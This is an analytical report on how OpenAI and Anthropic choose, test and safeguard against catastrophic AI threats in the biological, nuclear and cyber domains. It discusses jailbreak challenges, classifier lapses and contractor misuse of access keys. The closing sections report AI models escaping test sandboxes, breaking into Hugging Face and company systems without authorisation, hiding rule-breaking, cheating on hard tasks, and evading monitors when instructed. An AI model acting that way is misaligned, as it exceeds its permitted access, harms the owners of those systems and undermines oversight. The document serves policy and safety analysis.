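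Measurability, though, reflects the current state of testing more than the threat itself, and a threat can be severe even if no one has built a good test for it. OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Mature evaluations and safeguards come from earlier investment, so threats that attracted researchers years ago have an advantage. That advantage can grow, because companies keep improving the tests they run at every release. OpenAI's promise to develop tests for its research categories is meant to break this cycle, but it sets no deadline.

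The preference for what is easy to test can also affect which threats get tested within a category. OpenAI tracks chemical and biological weapons together but prioritises biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, reasoning that biological threats could be worse. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might therefore get less attention than it should.

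A threat can also stop being measurable. Anthropic reports that its methods for assessing automated research are saturating, meaning that models do so well on the tests that the scores no longer separate a capable model from a dangerous one. OpenAI says in its 2026 governance framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Read literally, its measurability criterion would instead remove a risk from the list once tests saturated, just as models became good enough to cause it.

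That precaution seems sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the entry rule. Uncertainty about measurement leads to stronger safeguards for a risk that is already on the list, yet it helps to keep other risks off. The other four criteria already limit the list to risks that are plausible, severe, new and irreversible, so including those that are hard to measure would not require a company to take precautions against an endless number of risks. If a risk meets those four criteria and is also hard to measure, that is arguably a further reason to worry.

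A company can make commitments about such risks without testing for them directly. One option is to trigger the commitments with a capability the company can measure. For long-range autonomy, which it treats as a research category, OpenAI proposes to require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model whenever a model reaches a high threshold in any tracked area. Another option is to replace a single score with a written argument. Anthropic assesses sabotage by combining evidence about how it trained the model, tests for dangerous goals, checks on whether the model could deceive those tests, and limits on how much the model can reason without writing anything down. An outsider can examine such an argument for gaps, but it provides no number to compare with the commitment, and two competent readers may disagree about whether it succeeds.

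### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a severe threat that fails the measurability test. They can instantly kill far more than thousands of people. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its research categories. It explained that the basics of weapon design are public, but building a working weapon takes extensive, classified expertise. A builder would also need fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion), specialised equipment and ballistics. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

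Secrecy makes it difficult to test whether a model can help with the hard parts of weapon design. Testers have to know the correct answers, and the people who know them may not share them with a company. Testers without clearance could ask the questions but could not tell a useful answer from a confident mistake. Even a well-designed test might be impossible to publish, because the questions alone could show which problems matter.

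OpenAI gives two reasons, however, with different implications. The physical barriers affect how much AI adds to the risk. A group that cannot get fissile material cannot build a bomb, even with excellent design advice, and governments can do more by guarding the material than an AI company can by filtering answers. This reason would justify AI developers giving nuclear weapons less attention even if models were easy to test. Secrecy does not affect how much a model could help and only prevents the company from finding out. A state programme that already had the material might benefit a great deal from advice on the remaining problems, and a company without access to secrets is least able to assess that case.

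The explanation fits radiological weapons poorly. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs neither fissile material nor a secret design. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources that could be used in one. Such a weapon would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear one, so it might fail OpenAI's severity criterion instead, unless contaminating a city centre did enough economic damage. OpenAI considers nuclear risks likely to be much more severe and gives them priority in its research. That is reasonable, but it leaves radiological weapons off the main list largely because of arguments about nuclear weapons.

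OpenAI still has some safeguards against nuclear and radiological risks. It trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests those refusals. If a model proved able to give meaningful help, OpenAI plans to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. But it has not published a threshold that outsiders could use to judge when this has happened, so the framework does not automatically require stronger safeguards or a halt to development at any level of nuclear ability.

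Legal duties have had a limited effect on which threats companies prioritise. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework covers nuclear and radiological weapons, as the European code requires. But where it defines levels of serious danger from weapons, it mentions only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI gives the same explanation as before. Anthropic's priority threats leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, while Google DeepMind's framework covers them.

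A government laboratory could partly solve the problem. Its staff could hold the questions and answers, test each new model in a secure facility and tell the company only whether the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI could automatically request such a test whenever a model reached a high level in another scientific field. The public would have to trust a result it could not check, even though checkability was the main reason for insisting on measurement. Still, a secret test that can stop a release offers more protection than a research category with no threshold.

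## How a biological weapons scenario shapes safeguards and their tests

Anthropic's work on biological weapons shows in detail how a developer turns a threat scenario into safeguards. The company has published the scenario it chose, much of what it built in response, and many of the test results. It prioritizes biological weapons because AI might supply the expertise that earlier attackers lacked.

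The scenario involves someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make and release a known weapon. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), this person would need detailed guidance from an AI model and would ask it dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to any model that might give such a person significant help. It first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and called the decision precautionary because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give such help.

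The ASL-3 standard requires a model to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic says it cannot quantify this requirement because nobody has solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons. It therefore interprets the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. Under that interpretation, a model can meet the standard while less likely paths stay open, so the protection it provides depends heavily on whether the company has judged the likely paths correctly.

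### What the classifiers block

The main obstacle is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, which check the user's messages and the model's answers in real time. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules about which content is dangerous and which is acceptable, produces training examples from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

The scenario's subject area determines what a safeguard's rules block. Before a May 2025 release, Anthropic tested its classifiers on three sets of biology questions. The classifiers blocked every item from an internal trial on planning a biological attack, 72.3% of a public virology test and 64.6% of a public test of hazardous knowledge. The lower figures are partly expected, because the public tests leave out the most dangerous questions to avoid helping attackers, and a classifier aimed at this scenario should let some of the rest through.

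Few people have much incentive to defeat a filter that covers only a narrow subject area, because most users never encounter it and those with a legitimate reason to get past it can apply for an exemption. Anthropic gives this as one reason it expects successful attacks to be rare.

### Why reliable jailbreaks matter most

A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request to get past a model's safeguards. Because the novice needs help for weeks, Anthropic worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in the subject, when they also leave the answers accurate and detailed.

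An unreliable jailbreak looks much less dangerous if the scenario assumes that the attacker needs sustained help over a long project. Suppose a jailbreak produces a correct answer 80% of the time. A novice who needs 30 correct answers and cannot recognise a wrong one has about a 0.1% chance of getting them all (0.8^30), while somebody who needs only one answer has an 80% chance. Real attackers can retry and compare answers, which would narrow the gap in practice but not close it.

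Anthropic tested for universal jailbreaks with a public challenge, using an earlier version of the classifiers that it had trained on chemical weapons. It set eight questions and scored each answer against details that an unguarded model usually gives. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. The four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. In a separate exercise, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a jailbreak that, on most questions, produced detail similar to an unguarded model's.

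The testers were more skilled than the scenario's novice, which makes sense because a novice would probably copy a jailbreak that someone else had posted online. Anthropic's grader also scored their attempts, an advantage that real attackers lack, and the testers needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question. However, the classifiers that Anthropic later released were smaller and had a stricter limit on false alarms, so they may have been easier to defeat than the ones in the challenge.

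The jailbroken answers were also less detailed than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. On the fifth, they averaged 5.1, against 8.6 for the unguarded model. Anthropic sees this as evidence that jailbreaks make a model less useful, although it concedes that much of the gap probably arose because testers moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

Anthropic tested the version it planned to release by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions. This gave about 10,000 test items, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Anthropic also collected attacks that had gotten an early version to give at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The new version blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for the system in the 3,000-hour exercise. Both tests used attacks that Anthropic already knew about.

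Developers need to repair safeguards quickly when new attacks appear. In one experiment, Anthropic had language models write variations on earlier jailbreaks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked harmless material more often. On one set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

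Anthropic predicted in 2025 that a good, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is reassuring if the novice needs continual advice, but less so if the novice can save up questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak is available. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak since the launch, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately.

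Anthropic has since changed the classifiers several times to make them harder to jailbreak and cheaper to run. Before a significant change, it generally holds a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. It raised the top payment from $26,000 to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people took part each month. It has also cut back a slower form of monitoring that searched past conversations for jailbreaks, because the results weren't useful enough. Bounty results may not be the best guide to what a determined attacker could do. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, that the UK's AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

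### Which thieves and which customers

Choosing a novice as the attacker also sets the standard for protecting the model weights. Someone with an undergraduate degree and little money is unlikely to break into an AI company, so Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

In May 2025, the month it first used ASL-3, Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders, which had previously covered only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

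That argument assumes that the thief doesn't share the model. An insider who put the weights online would give every novice the same unguarded access, and Anthropic could not fix the problem by retraining a classifier. The company considered this scenario and thinks it unlikely, partly because it expects to notice a public copy and have it taken down. But a takedown would not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

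Exemptions give attackers another way around the classifiers. Anthropic checks organisations by hand before it turns off the classifiers for their staff. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred people elsewhere had exemptions. People with US security clearances could also use a government version without classifiers. Since November 2025, large organisations have had to request exemptions for named employees instead of everyone. These checks suit the scenario well because a lone novice would struggle to pose as a pharmaceutical company, though he might still steal an employee's access key. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for stolen keys on criminal markets.

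### What the uplift trials measure

In Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The internet group scored 25% on average. People using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, 1.70 times as much, and people using the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times as much. Opus 4 fell below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set for ASL-3, but the margin of error was 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 3. Applying ASL-3 anyway was therefore reasonable.

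This trial tests the planning part of the novice scenario. Every plan written with Opus 4 contained at least one critical failure, so none would have worked as written. But two days is short compared with the months of advice the scenario assumes, and a novice with more time might find and correct the errors. The trial also cannot show whether someone could carry out a plan in a laboratory. Anthropic says experts disagree about how much practical skill matters.

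Anthropic has not repeated the trial for its more capable models. It assumes that they need ASL-3 and saves these expensive trials for weaker models whose status is unclear. This is sensible if the only question is whether to apply the protections. But without a trial, the company does not know how dangerous the more capable models are, and it would need to know this to judge whether ASL-3 is still enough.

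The trials reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 concern a different scenario, in which experts seek a novel weapon. In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise tried to write a step-by-step method for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their methods contained 5.6 critical failures on average, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic requires to rule out a dangerous level of help. Because participants were asked to reconstruct a virus rather than design a new one, the trial tested only some of the skills involved. In another trial, experts wrote reports on novel biological procedures. Some reports worried a few reviewers, but none worried all of them.

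A ratio such as 2.53 can also fail to show whether AI let people do things that were previously beyond them, which is thezvi's greater worry. He is not very concerned by a study of 2025 models, cited in Anthropic's August report, that found an uplift of 1.42 times, since AI speeds up most mental work. The trial's results of 25% and 63% do not settle whether AI gave people new abilities, because neither group produced a workable plan. For real cases of misuse, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) defines uplift differently, by the speed, scale and depth of what an attacker achieved.

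Trials with people are only part of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The results are easy to compare between companies, but the questions test a model's knowledge, and the novice scenario depends on whether the model can guide an inexperienced person through a long project.

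### A well-resourced team seeking a novel weapon

In another scenario, the actor is a team with laboratories, millions of dollars and trained scientists who don't need a tutor. The team, perhaps working for a secret state programme, wants a weapon worse than anything in nature. Anthropic compares the model's role here to that of a group of world-class experts who suggest hypotheses and improve designs.

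Many of the safeguards no longer fit when the attacker is a well-funded team. Needing fifty hours of skilled work to find a jailbreak might stop a student, but at Anthropic's top 2025 bounty that work comes to $26,000, which the team could easily afford. The assumption that an attacker needs sustained help is also weaker. thezvi argues that a group may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so a single conversation could make a large difference. In that case, one lucky answer would matter more than a reliable jailbreak. The team might also pass the checks for an exemption, because it could look like an ordinary research organisation and might even be one.

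The security standard also does not match the scenario, since ASL-3 does not cover state-backed thieves and one of the scenario's actors is a state programme. For models that cross the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. For its own part, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

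The likelihood of the scenario is very uncertain. thezvi quotes estimates from Anthropic's August report: a 1% to 10% chance that each potential actor makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt produces such a weapon, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses it or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. He quotes an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten actors. He thinks some of the figures are too low given the historical record. He also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much help AI provides, which seems right, since an AI company's safeguards are supposed to reduce that chance.

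#### Evaluations that need scarce experts

A company can test the novice scenario by comparing amateurs who use a model with amateurs who don't. Testing the expert scenario requires people who can recognise a good new idea in a dangerous field, and few people can. Automated tests do not replace these experts. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology where people with PhDs scored 0.14, but Anthropic gave the result little weight because it could not say what score would indicate danger. Experts who questioned the model for two days found that it was fast and drew on a wide range of literature, but was poor at distinguishing promising ideas from implausible ones.

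The conclusion that a model is safe therefore relies heavily on a few people's judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees that the model probably falls below the threshold for novel weapons. But it estimates that the key evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. The reviewers also think one automated test gave human participants two to ten times the model's resources, which would make the model look weaker than it is. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its chemical and biological findings before release, although it had done so for other risks.

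#### Filters that block legitimate research

Filters are harder to design for this scenario because the dangerous questions look like ordinary science. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that skilled attackers exploit this ambiguity by presenting harmful work as normal research. WDBO (2026) reported that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

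As of February 2026, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the uses that might help with novel weapons. It feared that doing so would seriously hinder beneficial research, and it was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would justify that harm. It then launched a more capable model, Fable 5, and blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities, answers the blocked questions instead.

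Anthropic chose this broad filter because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the constitution with exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which reduced blocked biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but the 85% figure does not show how many it misses.

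Patients can now ask Fable 5 about test results, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work. They can apply to a verification programme that offers some Claude models with looser biological safeguards. Unlike the narrow filter, a broad one also gives thousands of frustrated scientists a legitimate reason to look for a way around it.

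### Two wordings of the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026 and kept the new wording in July. It said the revision would better match the threat it had in mind.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
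| How much help | Significant help in creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Enough to replace a scarce world-leading specialist, so that the team can go all the way from design to deployment |
| Size of harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The July version requires more help from the model than the February version did, but less damage from the weapon. If a model halved the time that a team with its own leading specialist needed to build a weapon much worse than COVID-19, this would probably count as significant help under the February version but not under the July one, because the model did not replace the specialist. If a model did replace the specialist, and the resulting weapon would be about as damaging as COVID-19, this would count under the July version but not under the February one, which required far greater damage.

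A good reason to prefer the July wording is that any capable scientific assistant gives an expert team significant help, so a threshold based on help alone may be a poor measure of danger. Replacing a specialist is a more definite standard, and a company could try to test for it by comparing the model with a specialist. But thezvi objects that the wording now covers only one route to a weapon. A model that removed several smaller obstacles for a team of good but not exceptional scientists might be just as dangerous without replacing anyone.

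The difference already matters in practice. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the February wording, such a model would seem to cross the threshold, provided that the weapon could do enough damage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepts in its August report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold.

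Anthropic still protected the models, and its broad filter on Fable 5 went well beyond the novice scenario. But the company adopted that filter at its own discretion, without a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. It could therefore relax the filter without breaking the promise attached to the threshold, which is a loss for anyone who relied on the February wording.

### Eleven months without classifiers

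From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A software marker intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers to the traffic. Outside vendors hired the contractors, and many of them lacked the screening to stop even the novice in Anthropic's scenario.

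Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search for harmful biological content in every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen conversations from the safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or harmful purposes.

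Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument assumes the original scenario, in which a novice needs weeks of guidance and a short conversation could provide little of it. But the company had earlier said it was not confident about this assumption. A novice might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and an expert might need even less help. The length of the conversations is therefore only weak evidence against scenarios other than the original one.

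The search of the messages is better evidence because it does not depend on length. It is weakest for safety testing, where people ask dangerous questions as part of the job. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired to do this work. If the 30 conversations that staff read came from the 378 flagged ones, and five of those 378 were malicious, there was roughly a 66% chance that staff read none of the five. The search was also better suited to finding a novice's direct questions than an expert's questions, which might have looked like normal research.

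The lapse let large numbers of people use an unguarded model, the situation that Anthropic's scenario was supposed to prevent, and nobody needed a jailbreak or a stolen copy. The company had overlooked these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. In August it raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" and said that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist. thezvi agrees that this is the main concern. If someone told him they had defeated the classifiers, he would think it quite possible that they had bypassed them without a jailbreak.

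A related incident supports his point. The Next Web reports that in April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking answers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Years of work to make classifiers harder to fool would not have prevented either incident, but simply checking that they were running on every platform might have.

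### Which safeguards help against other threats

The method behind the classifiers transfers well between subjects. Anthropic used it on chemical weapons for the public challenge, on biological weapons for its released models, and later on cyberattacks. But each finished classifier recognises only the subject in its training examples. Test results are also hard to generalise. The fifty hours it took to defeat a chemical weapons filter is a poor guide to how long a biological or cyber filter would last, and Anthropic found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others even within one subject.

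The emphasis on universal jailbreaks suits other threats only if they also require long, reliable help. A criminal who wants one convincing fraud message can keep trying until a jailbreak works, and he can easily tell when it has. A jailbreak that fails nine times out of ten is still useful to him, so a bug bounty that pays most for universal jailbreaks encourages testers to overlook the kind that matters for fraud.

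Weight security is useful beyond the biological weapons scenario, because a thief could also use a stolen model for fraud or hacking. But Anthropic did not design it to stop hostile states, so it offers much less protection against them. Monitoring for stolen access keys also helps against other kinds of misuse. It might have caught the gang at the water utility before they reached the chlorine pumps, whereas a biological classifier would not have flagged the instruction to change a dose, which would have looked routine.

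These measures do little about a trusted model that sabotages the work it is given. Vetting users, for example, does not help because the user has done nothing wrong. Logging is more useful, since staff can search the same records for a contractor asking about viruses and for a model tampering with safety research. But a fault in a shared safeguard weakens the defense against both threats. While the contractor platforms' marker was switching off the logs, any other check that relied on them would have missed the traffic too.

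## Offensive cyber capability and the different decisions companies made about it

Anthropic and OpenAI both give biological weapons high priority. OpenAI also tracks offensive cyber capability and sets thresholds for it, while Anthropic leaves cyberattacks off its priority list and has no cyber threshold in its scaling policy. In 2026, each company built a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended software. Their decisions are therefore some evidence of how listing a threat affects what a company does, though the companies also differ in other ways.

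### OpenAI's tiers and the delay to Astra

The governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 has three tiers for offensive cyber capability:

- Tier 1: the model helps no more than public sources do, or gives technical help with attacks that use known methods.
- Tier 2: the model removes a bottleneck that stops small organisations from attacking on a large scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.
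- Tier 3: the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Tier 3 has almost the same wording as "Critical", the level above "High" and the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Tier 2 describes what a small organisation could do with the model, while Tier 3 describes what the model could do nearly alone, so Tier 3 applies equally well to a model that a criminal uses as a tool and to one that acts without permission.

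OpenAI's models approached these levels quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that their scores on "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

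On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

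In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical.

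It released the model two days later, as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. Advanced cybersecurity work was initially open only to a small group of testers. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on refusal training, classifiers and monitoring. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Some of that gap may come from the tests themselves, because the attacks in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests were designed to defeat earlier models, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

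### Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing and Fable

Anthropic had faced a similar decision four months earlier. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. In the system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

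*Overview*, a summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and scored 0.83 on the CyberGym test, where the previous best was 0.67. It succeeded 84% of the time in a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was the first model to get all the way through a private simulated network that outside testers had built.

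These results would have made it difficult to set a threshold in advance. CyberGym showed an improvement of about a quarter, while success rates on the Firefox test rose more than fivefold. Cybench could no longer distinguish between strong models of differing ability.

The scaling policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. *Overview* attributes the decision to cyber capability and says the policy's requirements played no part. Anthropic also prepared a separate risk report under the policy, which rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". An outsider who followed only the policy's formal process would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to withhold the model.

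On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos and AI Safety*. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards and is available only to selected partners.

Selling the model in two forms makes sense because, as in biology, a filter aimed at attackers also blocks legitimate work. A hospital's security team has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often has to show that the flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay for the repair. The company therefore has to decide which customers to trust as well as which questions to allow, and if someone hijacks a partner's account, Mythos 5 has no cyber classifiers to stop them.

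The companies had classified the threat differently, but OpenAI adopted much the same arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and fewer restrictions for defenders it trusts. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published three days after the Astra warning, introduced two levels of access for approved defenders and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November.

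### Whether cyberattacks belong on the list

The argument for leaving cyberattacks off the list is based partly on the damage they have done so far. NotPetya, one of the most destructive on record, spread through companies around the world in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. That is far above California's minimum of $1 billion but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's severity criterion, and a pandemic can kill millions of people. Defenders can also respond while a cyberattack is happening by disconnecting machines, restoring backups and sending a patch to millions of computers within days, much faster than anyone can vaccinate a population. Anthropic's selection criteria, which take account of past damage and how much warning people would have, also support leaving cyberattacks off.

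AI may also strengthen cyber defence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may be temporary. If the advantage is temporary, it is a better argument for giving defenders early access than for treating the threat as minor.

Past cyberattacks are a weak guide to future damage because few people have been able to carry out a serious one. If AI let ten times as many groups try and doubled each group's chance of success, the expected damage would rise twentyfold, even if no single attack were worse than before. One flaw in widely used software can also affect hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day, with too few specialists to help them all.

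Responding is also harder when the target is critical infrastructure. Backups restore data, but they do not repair a damaged turbine, and the water utility's customers would be ill before anyone changed the stolen password. Patching can be slow too. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched on 7 April. The figure is high partly because the model had found the flaws recently, but an attacker with a similar model could have found them before the maintainers fixed them. AI systems have since found weaknesses in cryptography, which can take much longer to replace than an ordinary program.

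The best argument for listing cyberattacks is that they can be a step in other catastrophes. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any biological classifier, and a model would probably need to break into computers to escape its developer's control. Anthropic ranks sabotage by how much more likely it would make other disasters, and cyber capability would rank high by the same measure. Anthropic could reply that it already counts these dangers under sabotage and weight security, so a separate entry would count them twice. That objection is fair when estimating risk but less convincing when setting thresholds, because a model could become a far better hacker without crossing any threshold for weapons or automated research.

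Anthropic has proposed that the law list cyberattacks among the risks large AI developers must test for. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June and addressed mainly to the US federal government, names four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Anthropic chose them because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because AI could plausibly enable it soon. The proposal would require large developers to test their models for each risk, publish the results, report at least every six months on the risk that remains after safeguards, and let an independent evaluator check their assessment.

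This does not strictly contradict the scaling policy. A law has to cover developers that would otherwise do nothing, and the proposal would require tests and reports without setting a capability threshold. But Anthropic's reasons for including the four risks resemble its reasons for choosing its own priority threats. If those reasons justify legal requirements for every large developer in the country, it is hard to see why they do not justify a cyber threshold in Anthropic's own policy.

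### Models under test that acted on real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from both companies broke into real computers during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

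OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, after a mistake left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access.

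In all these tests, the models ran with reduced cyber safeguards or none, which the European Commission's code encourages. This is sensible, but it means the models most capable of hacking ran with the least protection.

The incidents do not fit neatly under misuse or loss of control. People had asked the models to attack something, as in misuse, but nobody wanted the attacks that took place, as in loss of control, and there was no malicious user to identify or ban. Some of the models' behavior also looks like an honest mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, and that one fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's preliminary finding is that the models were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task and may have explained away signs that the systems were real, neither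 of which requires a secret long-term plan.

In April, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) gave an early warning in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urging policymakers to stop viewing Mythos Preview only as a tool for misuse. *Overview* reports that earlier versions of the model had escaped test environments and hidden that they had broken rules.

Safeguards against misuse could have done little in these cases. Vetting users does not help when the user is an authorised tester, and a classifier that blocks attacks has to be off for the test to work. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but they were not running where the breach began. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the environment, check the seal before each evaluation, and stop any run that goes out of bounds. It also asks them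 to instruct the model not to go online, instead of telling it that it can't, and to confirm the task is possible, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for another way to complete it.

OpenAI now treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate pathways to cyber harm, and requires safeguards against both. Based on the Hugging Face incident, it built a test that gives models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs in one version of the test, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would also get a perfect score. OpenAI later added a note to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra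 can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to.

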